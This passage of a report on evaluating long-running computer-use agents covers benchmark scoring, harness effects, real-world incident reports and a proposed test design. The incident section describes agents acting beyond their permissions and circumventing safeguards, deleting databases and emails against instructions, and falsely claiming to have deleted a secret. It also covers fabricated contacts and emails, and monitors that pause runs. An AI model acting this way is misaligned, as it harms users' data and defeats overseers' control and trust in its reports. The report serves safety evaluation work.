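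A subgoal counts as complete if the agent completed it at any step, even if a later action undid it. An agent could fill in a cell at step 20, overwrite it at step 60 and still get the point. Subgoal scoring therefore also needs a check of the end state.

### The same agent at 45% and 85%

MyPCBench shows how hard it can be to tell why a score changed. Jang and colleagues report that its judge, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, checks each requirement separately against the agent's actions and screenshots. An agent that works mainly in the terminal leaves few screenshots, so Hu and colleagues had their judge read terminal output and tool responses as well. They report that GPT-5.5's score rose from the official 45.1% to 85.0%.

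The two figures use different measures of success. The first is the share of tasks in which a single run met every requirement, and the second is the share completed in at least one of three runs. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 45.1% chance on every task, three attempts would give

$$1 - (1 - 0.451)^3 = 83.5\%$$

without any change of judge. Real runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so repetition alone would probably add less. Hu and colleagues also allowed 150 steps instead of 100. They have a good argument that screenshots understate the work of terminal agents, but these two figures can't show by how much.

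### Would it happen again?

Two measures describe repeated runs. Let $p_x$ be the agent's chance of completing task $x$ in one run. Averaged over tasks,

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[1-(1-p_x)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[p_x^{\,k}\right]$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of $0.8^4$, or 41%. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 80% on both. An average success rate of 80% is therefore compatible with any pass^4 from 41% to 80%, depending on how much the agent's chance of success varies between tasks.

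*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 676 macOS tasks. The best agent completed 73.7% in a single attempt. Over four attempts, its success rate was 85.2% if one success was enough and 58.6% if all four had to succeed. The 676 tasks are 169 original tasks in four variants each, with different wording, names and dates. Both four-attempt rates match whole numbers of original tasks (144 and 99 of 169), so the four attempts may be the four variants rather than exact repeats.

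Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran the same OSWorld tasks repeatedly in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026). The last column of the table shows what pass^3 would be if every task had the same chance of success.

| Agent | One run | All three runs | All three, if equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 (Agent S3 harness) | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
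| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

The agents' results were much more consistent across runs than they would be if every task had the same chance of success, so success depended heavily on the task. Chance still mattered, since GPT-5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of tasks. Over ten runs, it completed about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

Random word choice by the model explains little of this. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it, two small open models became more consistent and a third became less so. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what the checking script required raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's to 67.3%. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from the scoring, because an agent could follow a reasonable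 reading of a vague instruction in one run and the one the script checked for in the next.

Repeating long tasks is expensive. At Claude Opus 4.8's June cost, running all of OSWorld 2.0 four times would cost about $31,000. ShellBench runs each task three times, which reveals little about any one task. By the same calculation as for a series of steps without errors, an agent that succeeds all three times could still have a failure rate of up to 63% on that task, at 95% confidence. Three runs per task are more informative when averaged over many tasks.

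The right measure depends on how someone will use the agent. Pass^k suits a task such as a weekly report that nobody checks, while pass@k is relevant if a person can recognise a good result and discard the bad ones. Pass@k also assumes that the machine returns to its starting state between attempts. This happens in a benchmark, but in a real session three attempts at a bank transfer may make three payments.

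### Is it the model or the harness?

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised an agent's scores without changing its model. Its harness divides the work among three roles, all filled by the same model. A manager keeps a written list of requirements and chooses the next subtask, and an executor with an empty context carries it out. An auditor then inspects the machine without changing it, and the manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it.

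| Test | Model | Comparison harness | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

In one WeaveBench task, a dialog box in the network tool Wireshark stopped responding. In the ordinary harness, the agent noticed this but kept returning to the box for more than 400 steps. With LongHorizon-Harness, the manager recorded the failed attempt and sent later executors to collect the missing evidence elsewhere, which raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92.

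The WeaveBench result is the strongest because both runs used Claude Code with the same permissions, but the new harness used 2.3 times as many tokens. WeaveBench also requires evidence of how the agent did the work, so an auditor that checks for it is especially useful there. In another case, the ordinary agent edited a document's underlying file directly. The headings looked right, but the agent scored zero because it skipped the required steps in LibreOffice.

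The evidence from OSWorld 2.0 is weaker. Qwen rose from 3 to 9 of 108 tasks, and Claude from 7 to 12 of 34. Either difference could be due to chance. The comparison runs also took one screen action at a time, while the new harness could use the command line as well. Partial scores rose by 13.7 points for Qwen and 11.1 for Claude, which is better evidence of real improvement.

Permissions may also affect the score. Ma and colleagues gave their agents full administrator rights, which the official WeaveBench runs did not have. With those rights, Qwen 3.7-Plus in plain Claude Code scored 51.8%, while the best official score was 41.2%, from Claude Opus 4.7.

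In MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% of tasks with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, 66.9% in the Agent S3 harness and 73.7% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 did better without a harness, at 58.4%, so the choice of harness can also change which model scores highest. Fu and colleagues traced OpenClaw's advantage to its library of skills, which are prepared aids for particular kinds of task. On tasks that no skill covered, most models did worse in OpenClaw than without a harness. A test whose tasks match the library will therefore overstate how well the agent handles unfamiliar work.

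### Are long-run failures just engineering faults?

One objection to results like these is that long-run failures are engineering faults that a better harness will remove, so they are weak evidence about AI models. The compaction experiments support this objection, because putting a dropped rule back into the summary stopped the violations without changing the model. An agent stuck at an unresponsive dialog box for 400 steps also looks like a problem that ordinary software could catch.

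But no harness has come close to eliminating failures on long desktop tasks. With LongHorizon-Harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus still left 99 of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks incomplete, and Claude Opus 4.7 left 22 of 34. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that auditing can reveal a wrong result but can't give the model an ability it lacks. The takeover experiments support this, since even the exact commands for correcting an error did little to help models finish the task.

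An auditor is also a judge, so it can make the same errors as the judges in AgentHorizon. A separate context protects the auditor from the executor's mistaken reasoning, but if both run on the same model, they may still misread the same screen or overlook the same side effect.

The objection is right about some failures, such as lost rules and endless retries, but unproven for the rest. To measure how much the model and the harness each contribute, a tester would have to run several models in several harnesses on the same long tasks, with equal permissions and budgets. Until then, a long-run score describes a model and a harness together. If a company replaces either one in an update, the old score may no longer apply.

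### What to report beside the score

Testers should report a long-run score with the number of runs per task and the measure of success, since "85%" can mean that the agent completed 85% of tasks in at least one of three runs or in every run. They should also state the model, the harness and its version, the agent's permissions, the limits on steps and time, and the benchmark release. If a judge decided the result, they should state what evidence it was given and how often it accepted runs that people rejected and rejected runs that people accepted. Scoring scripts need the same check, on passes as well as failures. Testers should also report a partial score and a separate count of side effects alongside the completion rate.

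*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* also recommends reporting the cost per verified success and publishing full records, with screenshots and tool output, so that others can check the verdicts. Without screenshots, one of its two judge models found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

Agents can rank differently by cost per completed task than by completion rate. In XLANG Lab's June experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 completed more of OSWorld 2.0 than GPT-5.5 did, but it cost roughly $350 per completed task, compared with roughly $190 for GPT-5.5. Neither figure includes the time a person would need to check which tasks the agent had completed.

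## What monitoring and incident reports show about agents in real use

A benchmark score covers only the conditions the tester thought of when choosing the tasks, the machine and the step limit, but agents in real use also meet conditions that nobody planned. Evidence about real use comes from companies that monitor their own agents, projects that leave agents running for weeks or months, and people whose agents have destroyed their data. It shows that certain failures happen outside the laboratory, and sometimes why, but rarely how often they happen.

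### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry about two months earlier. During this use, the model sometimes acted outside its permissions in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not predicted, and the company paused access.

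OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence. Earlier models usually stopped at an obstacle and returned to the user, while this one often kept trying. One incident took the model about an hour, so a test that censored runs at half an hour would have missed it.

OpenAI concluded that a test is most useful when its runs resemble real ones in kind and length. It also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and that training on this helped the new model follow its instructions for longer. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result the user would never have approved. The guardrail in OSGuard checked one action at a time, so it could not have detected this problem.

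There is little evidence that the new safeguards work. OpenAI replayed a small set of jobs in which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only minor cases, but it gives no counts. OpenAI had used the same incidents to develop the safeguards, so the replay doesn't test how well they handle unfamiliar failures. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention for several weeks, but it doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate even an upper bound on the rate.

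Tests before release can still be useful. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though it gives no figures for this either.

### How long people leave agents working

Most agents work for much shorter stretches than OpenAI's model. Some of the best public figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't fully explain it.

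A session can contain many turns that all change the same files. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, average use was 20 hours a week. Someone who uses the agent four hours a day may never leave it alone for more than a few minutes, but by evening it is working with files it changed that morning. Short turns give the user more chances to spot a mistake, but they don't stop state from accumulating.

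Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for the newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

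Anthropic separately examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. Claude judged that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 318 calls, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, would include two or three irreversible actions. The share may be higher in office work, since nearly half of the calls examined were for software engineering.

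Anthropic also found that people were less involved in harder work, with human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. It couldn't link these calls into sessions, so it doesn't know whether irreversible actions tend to come late in a session or in clusters. All these figures come from one company's customers and are most of a year old.

### AI Village

AI Village, one of the longest public deployments of computer-use agents, has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account with email and documents, and a group chat with the other agents. From April to December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity, and each goal took 20 to 80 hours. The project has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours a day, as Kozobarich reports in *What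 To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026).

After every 40 actions, the harness prompts an agent to write down the information it will keep, then restarts it with those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. A run of 318 actions would include seven of these restarts, and the agents in the village are restarted this way for months.

Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, found that summarising preserves conclusions better than doubts. A note may state that a document has no errors but omit that the agent read only half of it. The agent can check such a claim against its action log within a session, but after several rounds of summarising it has only the claim. The agents can search the village's history but seldom do, so the search tool OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra for a similar purpose may help less than hoped.

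Summaries can also distort a note without deleting it. Gemini 3.1 had listed some discussion threads to avoid because the agents there were only talking to each other in circles. After it compressed its memory, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) traced the change by checking the original memory file. The compaction experiments described earlier mainly checked whether a rule was still in the summary, which would miss a note whose meaning had changed.

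Another agent's memory may have prolonged its failure. While trying to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its notes and came to treat each new misclick as another system bug. It spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. AI Village runs only one copy of each model, with one memory, so it is unclear whether a fresh copy would have done the same. A tester could find out by giving the same task to a copy with an empty memory.

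False information also spread between agents and to strangers. OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents treated it as real and each lost more than eight hours as a result. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing made-up claims about charity partnerships or a game's popularity. Only dozens reached a real address. The organisers now require the agents to get approval before contacting people.

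Agents from late 2025 did much better than those from that spring, and GPT-5.2 did not abandon its goals or invent resources as o3 had. But real-world results are a poor measure of this progress. The village's 2026 fundraiser raised $510, while less capable agents had raised about $2,000 the year before. The organisers attribute the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, which shrank partly because they had closed the chat to visitors. They describe the project's observations as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not that it usually does.

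### *Agents of Chaos*

The agents in AI Village mostly worked undisturbed. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty researchers to try to break six agents over two weeks. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness. Each had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account, a command line and access to the chat service Discord.

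In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, it wiped its own email set-up and claimed that the secret was gone. The owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The agent had changed the local email program, but the message was on a remote server. A script that checked only the local machine would have found no trace of the email and passed the run.

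In another case, a researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file that it was also updating. The agent started two background scripts on the owner's server that would never stop by themselves, then said the setup was complete. In a bounded run, the reset would have removed the scripts before they could cause trouble.

The researchers also told two agents to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the size of ten accessibility trees at the upper end of OSWorld's usual range. A session can therefore run for days without producing a long history. Most of the agents' activity over the two weeks began with a message from a person, and scheduled tasks often failed to start, so the study is better evidence about persistent state than about long unattended work.

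Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. Researchers who set out to cause failures will find more of them than ordinary users would, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

### An inbox large enough to trigger compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to review her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it deleted hundreds of emails. Yue wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to kill the processes, which Windows Central also reported in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

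The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary omitted her instruction to wait. If so, the failure was caused by the amount of text in the session rather than its duration. Her weeks of use had provided no evidence about compaction because the small inbox never filled the context window.

Her explanation is plausible, since the inbox experiment described earlier produced the same failure under controlled conditions. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction telling the agent to be proactive. Yue had removed all the ones she could find but said she might have missed one, and when she described the incident she had not worked out whether she had.

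Where she gave the instruction may have mattered. Shapira and colleagues describe workspace files that OpenClaw inserts into the model's context on every turn. A rule in one of those files should survive compaction, while a rule in an ordinary message survives only if the agent saves it or the compaction summary includes it.

### A credential from elsewhere at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The Australian Computer Society summarised his account and the cloud provider's response.

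Crane wrote that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It did this using access to the cloud provider, Railway, that it had found elsewhere and that was unrelated to its task. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The latest backups were in the same volume, so PocketOS at first had only a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered more recent data and changed its interface.

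The main cause was that the agent found a credential in one place and used it in another, where it gave the agent far more power than the task required. As Crane describes it, the failure did not depend on a long session or on anything the agent had done earlier. A thirty-step test could have revealed the failure if the test machine had contained such a credential and the task had given the agent a reason to use it.

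### Directory links in an old test copy

A developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to a program for analysing historical stock-option data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to replace an old test copy. When it deleted that copy, it also deleted 48,218 of the developer's live files, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

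The old test copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another folder. These junctions pointed to the live files. The agent had written a deletion script that avoided symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but Volny's Czech report *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that a junction is not a symbolic link. The script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. It also destroyed most of the local version history, so the developer could still list thousands of file names from it but could not use it to restore their contents.

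Accumulated state explains the failure better than session length does. The old copy was left over from earlier work and contained links that made an ordinary clean-up dangerous. If the agent had received the eleventh job first, on the same disk, the same script would have deleted the same files. The failure did come in the last job, but if one job in eleven goes wrong at random, it will be the last one 9% of the time, and nothing in either report suggests that the agent had become less careful. A short test that started from a copy of this disk could have revealed the problem.

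The only source for the incident is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The technical account is consistent, but no outside party has confirmed it.

### An ordinary programming error

Some damage has none of these causes. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files left by other agents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the agent deleted his home directory while testing that the script would refuse to do so. The safety check correctly identified the directory as dangerous to delete, but the clean-up step after the test reused the variable that held the directory's name, and so deleted it. Guillemot recovered most of his data.

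A programmer could make this mistake in a five-minute job. Unusually, Anthropic's harness had flagged the work as risky and switched from Fable to Claude Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8 before the deletion. Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable might have noticed the error. Nobody has tested this by giving the same job to Fable and Opus 4.8 several times. Benchmarks usually keep one model for the whole run, so they wouldn't reveal problems caused by a switch.

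### Missing denominators

We couldn't calculate how often agents do damage even from a perfect list of incidents. We would also need a denominator, such as the number of sessions or the number of deletions that agents carried out, and incident reports don't include one. Fifty lost databases would be much more alarming in 10,000 sessions than in 100 million.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorted 199 agent incidents and found that only 72 had caused harm in real use. Most of the rest were attacks demonstrated by researchers or failures in vendors' own tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) also separates real harm from demonstrated weaknesses. Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, compared with 10 of data disclosure. This difference may partly reflect what people notice, since users are probably more likely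 to discover that files are missing than that an agent told a clinic about their meeting with a divorce lawyer.

Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents, or 34%, but software engineering also accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic examined. Comparing these shares can't show whether coding agents are more or less dangerous than other agents, because incidents and tool calls are different units and come from different sets of products.

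Researchers don't know how complete the lists are either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two public databases. They found 20 in one and 16 in the other, with only six in both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two such overlapping samples. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the samples and $m$ is the overlap, the estimate is

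$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 16}{6} \approx 53$$

Together the two databases list 30 different incidents, so by this estimate they miss more than two in five. The method assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Famous incidents probably appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. Differences in how the databases word their titles could also make it too high. The estimate covers only incidents that somebody made public, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that harm someone quietly prevents is less likely to reach a database.

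The reports also lack the details needed to study long sessions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 695 incidents and found that reports rarely record an agent's approval settings, whether it kept its state or whether it ran in the background. The reports therefore can't be used to check whether failures become more likely as a session goes on.

### Unconfirmed causes

The first explanation of an incident is sometimes wrong. In March 2026, a user blamed Claude Code for repeatedly destroying uncommitted changes to files. According to an update quoted on Hacker News, the user later found that the cause was a separate tool they had built, which reset the folder every time it checked for updates. Shapira and colleagues also mistakenly thought two of their agents were stuck in an endless exchange, and the owner shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

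An agent's own explanation is also weak evidence. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, which people have quoted as a confession. A model produces such an answer afterwards, from the history in its context and the wording of the question. The answer may be correct, or it may be a plausible story that fits what the user already believes. Rahman and colleagues found that even with the full record of a failed run, leading models usually misidentify where the first mistake happened.

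Agents' accounts of their own behavior can be far from what happened. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent wiped its email set-up and the next day published a post that presented the episode as confirmation that it would refuse harmful requests. OpenClaw's promise, in its apology to Yue, that the deletion wouldn't happen again deserves equally little weight as a prediction.

A log of the agent's actions and the text in its context at each step would be much better evidence. In Yue's case, the summary the harness wrote during compaction would show whether her instruction was still in the agent's context when it began to delete.

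## How to design a test of extended behaviour

Unlike incident reports, a test can provide a known number of runs, a full record of each run, and a comparison in which only the suspected cause differs. This section describes an illustrative test that nobody has run, though researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

The user in the test is Nadia, the fictional office manager of a small joinery firm. Her computer has email, a calendar, a spreadsheet program, a folder of documents and access to a mock accounting website. On Monday she tells the agent not to submit any payment until she has approved it.

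### One subtask in four conditions

The critical subtask is to handle a timber supplier's invoice. The agent has to find the amount, the supplier's account number, the due date and the order number, and enter them in the accounting site's payment form. Nadia's request doesn't repeat Monday's rule, so the agent has to remember that it must save a draft and stop. A script checks the four values, the draft and the list of submitted payments.

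The request, the values, the form and the script are the same in every condition. In the short conditions, the agent gets the subtask on a fresh machine, right after Nadia's rule. In the long conditions, it gets the subtask on Friday, after a week of other office jobs. With one surface, the four facts are on four pages of the accounting site, and the week's other jobs are there too. With several surfaces, the facts are in an email, a spreadsheet, the calendar and a PDF, and the other jobs are spread across these applications too. The tester has people try both versions beforehand to make sure they take about the same number of steps.

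Suppose the agent's success rates on the subtask are as follows.

| | One surface | Several surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 84% |
| Long | 80% | 60% |

On one surface, length costs the agent 10 points. In short runs, extra surfaces cost it 6. If the two effects simply added up, the agent would succeed 74% of the time in the fourth condition. The difference between that figure and the actual 60% is the interaction:

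$$(60 - 84) - (80 - 90) = -14 \text{ points}$$

A tester who ran only the first and last conditions would see a 30-point drop but couldn't tell how much of it came from length and how much from surfaces. Readers comparing the original OSWorld with OSWorld 2.0 have the same problem. The size of an interaction also depends on whether the tester compares differences or ratios, since an agent that starts at 20% can't lose 30 points. The tester should choose between them beforehand.

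All four conditions must use the same harness, permissions and method of carrying information from one session to the next. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, changing how a fresh session received earlier decisions raised the number of passes from 0 to 14 out of 15.

### A working week without a reset

Testers usually discard the machine after every task. Fu and colleagues, for example, destroy the container and have a clean one ready within 30 seconds. But Nadia's machine keeps its drafts, downloads, logins and mistakes from Monday to Friday, so damage done on Tuesday can become noticeable on Thursday.

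Changes left over from earlier tasks can also spoil the measurement. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a training system that usually just returns phones to the home screen between tasks, but occasionally resets them fully because accumulated changes could make some tasks trivial. If Nadia's agent already entered the timber invoice on Tuesday, Friday's subtask of entering it measures nothing. Just before that subtask, a script should check that the invoice still needs entering and can still be entered. The tester should report weeks that fail this check rather than drop them, because an agent that has deleted the invoice has failed.

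A long session can help an agent as well as harm it. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models streams of 16 to 32 tasks in 18 simulated applications. Each model ran every stream twice. The application kept its state between tasks both times, but in one run the harness erased the agent's saved notes and history after each task. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.2 points with its notes and history and 20.6 without them. The benchmark limits how much an agent may look up again, which makes notes especially valuable. Its agents also call software tools instead of using a screen.

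The benefit of keeping state may also shrink with time. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that kept their state across research tasks with agents that started each task afresh. The agents that kept their state led by 24 points a quarter of the way through the allotted time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline.

Nadia's test therefore measures the net effect of session length. If the agent does as well on Friday as on a fresh machine, familiarity with her files may be offsetting a loss of care. Adding a condition with the same machine but blank agent notes would help separate the two effects.

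A tester can also reset the machine midway to find out whether accumulated state helps or hurts. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) did this once in each long data-analysis task and compared the later answers with those from an uninterrupted run. The reset helped on tasks where the uninterrupted run had done badly and hurt on tasks where that run had done well. Some of this pattern would appear even if resets had no effect, because a run that did badly partly through bad luck will tend to do worse than a second run of the same task. A tester can avoid this problem by using one set of uninterrupted runs to sort the tasks by how well the agent did, and a separate set to compare with the reset runs.

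### Changes that arrive midway

In half of the tasks, the supplier sends a corrected invoice while the agent is working on the subtask. The correction arrives in all four conditions, so it doesn't add another difference between them. The test software sends it when the agent first opens the payment form, rather than at a fixed time, because a fast agent might already have finished by then.

A test should make some changes to the agent's environment without telling it. *ClawMark* (2026) has agents do tasks lasting two to six simulated working days. Overnight, the test software announces some changes in the morning message and makes others silently, for example by rewriting a row in a spreadsheet. On the 73 tasks that last three days, six of the seven models did worse on the second day than on the first. This may be because the second day's work was harder, since each day has its own requirements.

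Huang, Guo and colleagues also make silent changes. GPT-5.5 averaged 30.3 points on the tasks where a change first mattered, less than half its overall average. Again, those tasks may have been harder to begin with. Nadia's test can rule this out because it also runs the same subtask without the corrected invoice.

A simulated user can also react to what the agent does. In *Cowork-Gym* (2026), the simulated user reviews the agent's work after each stretch, corrects misunderstandings and edits the shared files. This is closer to working with a colleague, but two runs of the same task can receive different changes. Scheduled changes are therefore better for comparing conditions, though a reactive user is more likely to reveal failures that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

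### Forcing compaction

A tester can lower the threshold at which the harness compacts the history, so that compaction happens while the full history still fits in the context window. The agent can then continue from the same point with either the compacted history or the full one.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens in long coding and research tasks. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted their history 15 to 28 times per run on average. Task scores hardly changed for the two models with million-token windows. But on tasks that involved rebuilding a program from scratch, the first summary left out about one of the three rules against cheating, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. The agents could reread their progress on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

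A test that scores only finished work would miss this loss. So that the test can detect it, Nadia gives her rule in an ordinary message rather than a file. On Friday, before the subtask, the tester makes three copies of the session. One continues with the full history, one with the harness's summary, and one with that summary plus Nadia's rule. *The Missing Boundary* used a similar three-way comparison to separate the effect of shortening the history from the effect of losing the rule.

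To learn whether the agent still follows the rule, the tester has to watch what it does when it has a chance to break the rule. In this test, the payment form has a "Submit" button next to "Save draft", and the supplier has emailed to ask for prompt payment. Asking the agent whether it remembers the rule would remind it, so the tester should ask in a separate copy of the session.

Forced compaction shows what happens when a summary loses a rule, but not how often real sessions reach compaction, which depends on how quickly their history grows.

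### What must not change

The tester also compares the state of every surface before and after the week. If $\Delta$ is the set of items that changed, $R$ the changes the jobs required and $P$ those they permitted, the side effects are

$$\Delta \setminus (R \cup P)$$

On Nadia's machine, the things that must not change include the submitted payments, the suppliers' account numbers, last year's invoices, the sharing settings of her folders and the rules in her mailbox. An idle copy of the machine, left on for the same length of time, shows which logs and caches change without an agent.

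The before-and-after comparison has to include failed runs. *LegacyWorld* (2026) records the relevant state of a Windows machine before and after each run and checks it even when the agent gave up or ran out of time. The comparison also has to include the server behind each application, as the undeleted email in *Agents of Chaos* showed.

An end-state comparison misses two kinds of harm. An agent may delete a file on Tuesday and restore it on Thursday, which daily snapshots would reveal. It may also disclose information without changing anything on the machine, so the tester also needs the outgoing mail and network logs.

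These results should stay separate from the score. ClawMark has 55 "red-line" checks for things an agent must never do, such as deciding an insurance claim before the fire department's final report arrives. These checks carry a high weight but count toward the ordinary score, so an agent that fails one can still earn points for everything else.

### Copying a live desktop

Copying a session in progress makes several of these comparisons possible. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that copies a running Linux desktop with its open windows, programs, memory and files. The system briefly pauses the desktop, records which programs are running, and starts a second desktop. The two desktops share memory until either writes to it, so the system doesn't have to copy everything at once. With 16 copies running, cloning took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 seconds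 using CRIU, a standard tool for saving and restoring Linux programs.

Suppose Nadia's agent submits the payment on Friday. A single long run can't show why, so the tester goes back to a copy saved shortly before the payment and lets the agent continue from there 20 times. If it submits the payment in 18 of the 20 runs, something in the history or on the machine made that likely. If it does so in only one, the original result was mostly bad luck.

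The tester also has to copy the agent's history and notes, which may be stored outside the desktop. Copying disturbs the session slightly, because TClone closes connections to outside servers and each copy has to reconnect. A fair comparison therefore includes only copies, not the original session. TClone can't undo an email or a payment, so those actions need an imitation service or a person's approval. All 20 copies share one past, so the tester can't use them to estimate how often other weeks lead to the same point.

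A tester can reach a late state without a live copy by replaying recorded actions up to a chosen point, as Hu and colleagues did in CUA-Recovery. The tester then doesn't have to wait for a rare mistake to happen again, but this works only for mistakes that have already been recorded. Replaying is also slower than using a live copy. With the three-second pause that XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0 adds after each action, replaying 300 actions takes at least 15 minutes.

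### Borrowed and stitched histories

Using a prefilled history requires even fewer resources. The tester puts a ready-made record of earlier work into the agent's context, and the agent continues as if it had done that work itself. Every agent can then start from the same record. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gives all the models it compares the same opening steps from another model's run, after checking that those steps don't reveal the solution.

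However, the history isn't the agent's own. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, newer models inherited drift from GPT-4o mini. This shows how a model reacts to a bad history, but not how often it would produce one. The effect also depended heavily on the setting and was different in a simulated emergency room.

Testers can also stitch a long history together from unrelated pieces. *Lost in Context Compaction* joined conversations until they filled 100,000 tokens, an average of 128 per history, and inserted a rule at a chosen place. The compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of these rules. The researchers then tested 126 constraints that were already present in real coding runs. A crude method that keeps only the five latest turns kept 17.5% of these constraints, compared with at most 0.4% of the rules in stitched histories. Some agents had restated the constraint while they worked,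 which doesn't happen in a stitched history. Stitching exaggerated the loss for most methods, but no method kept more than 28.6% of the natural constraints.

On a desktop, the history must also match the state of the machine. If the history includes the agent moving a folder, the folder must be in its new location. Otherwise the test measures how the agent handles a contradiction that no real session would contain.

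### Tests rebuilt from incidents

Incidents can suggest test conditions that testers had overlooked. The inbox experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*, for example, began with the email deletions that Summer Yue reported.

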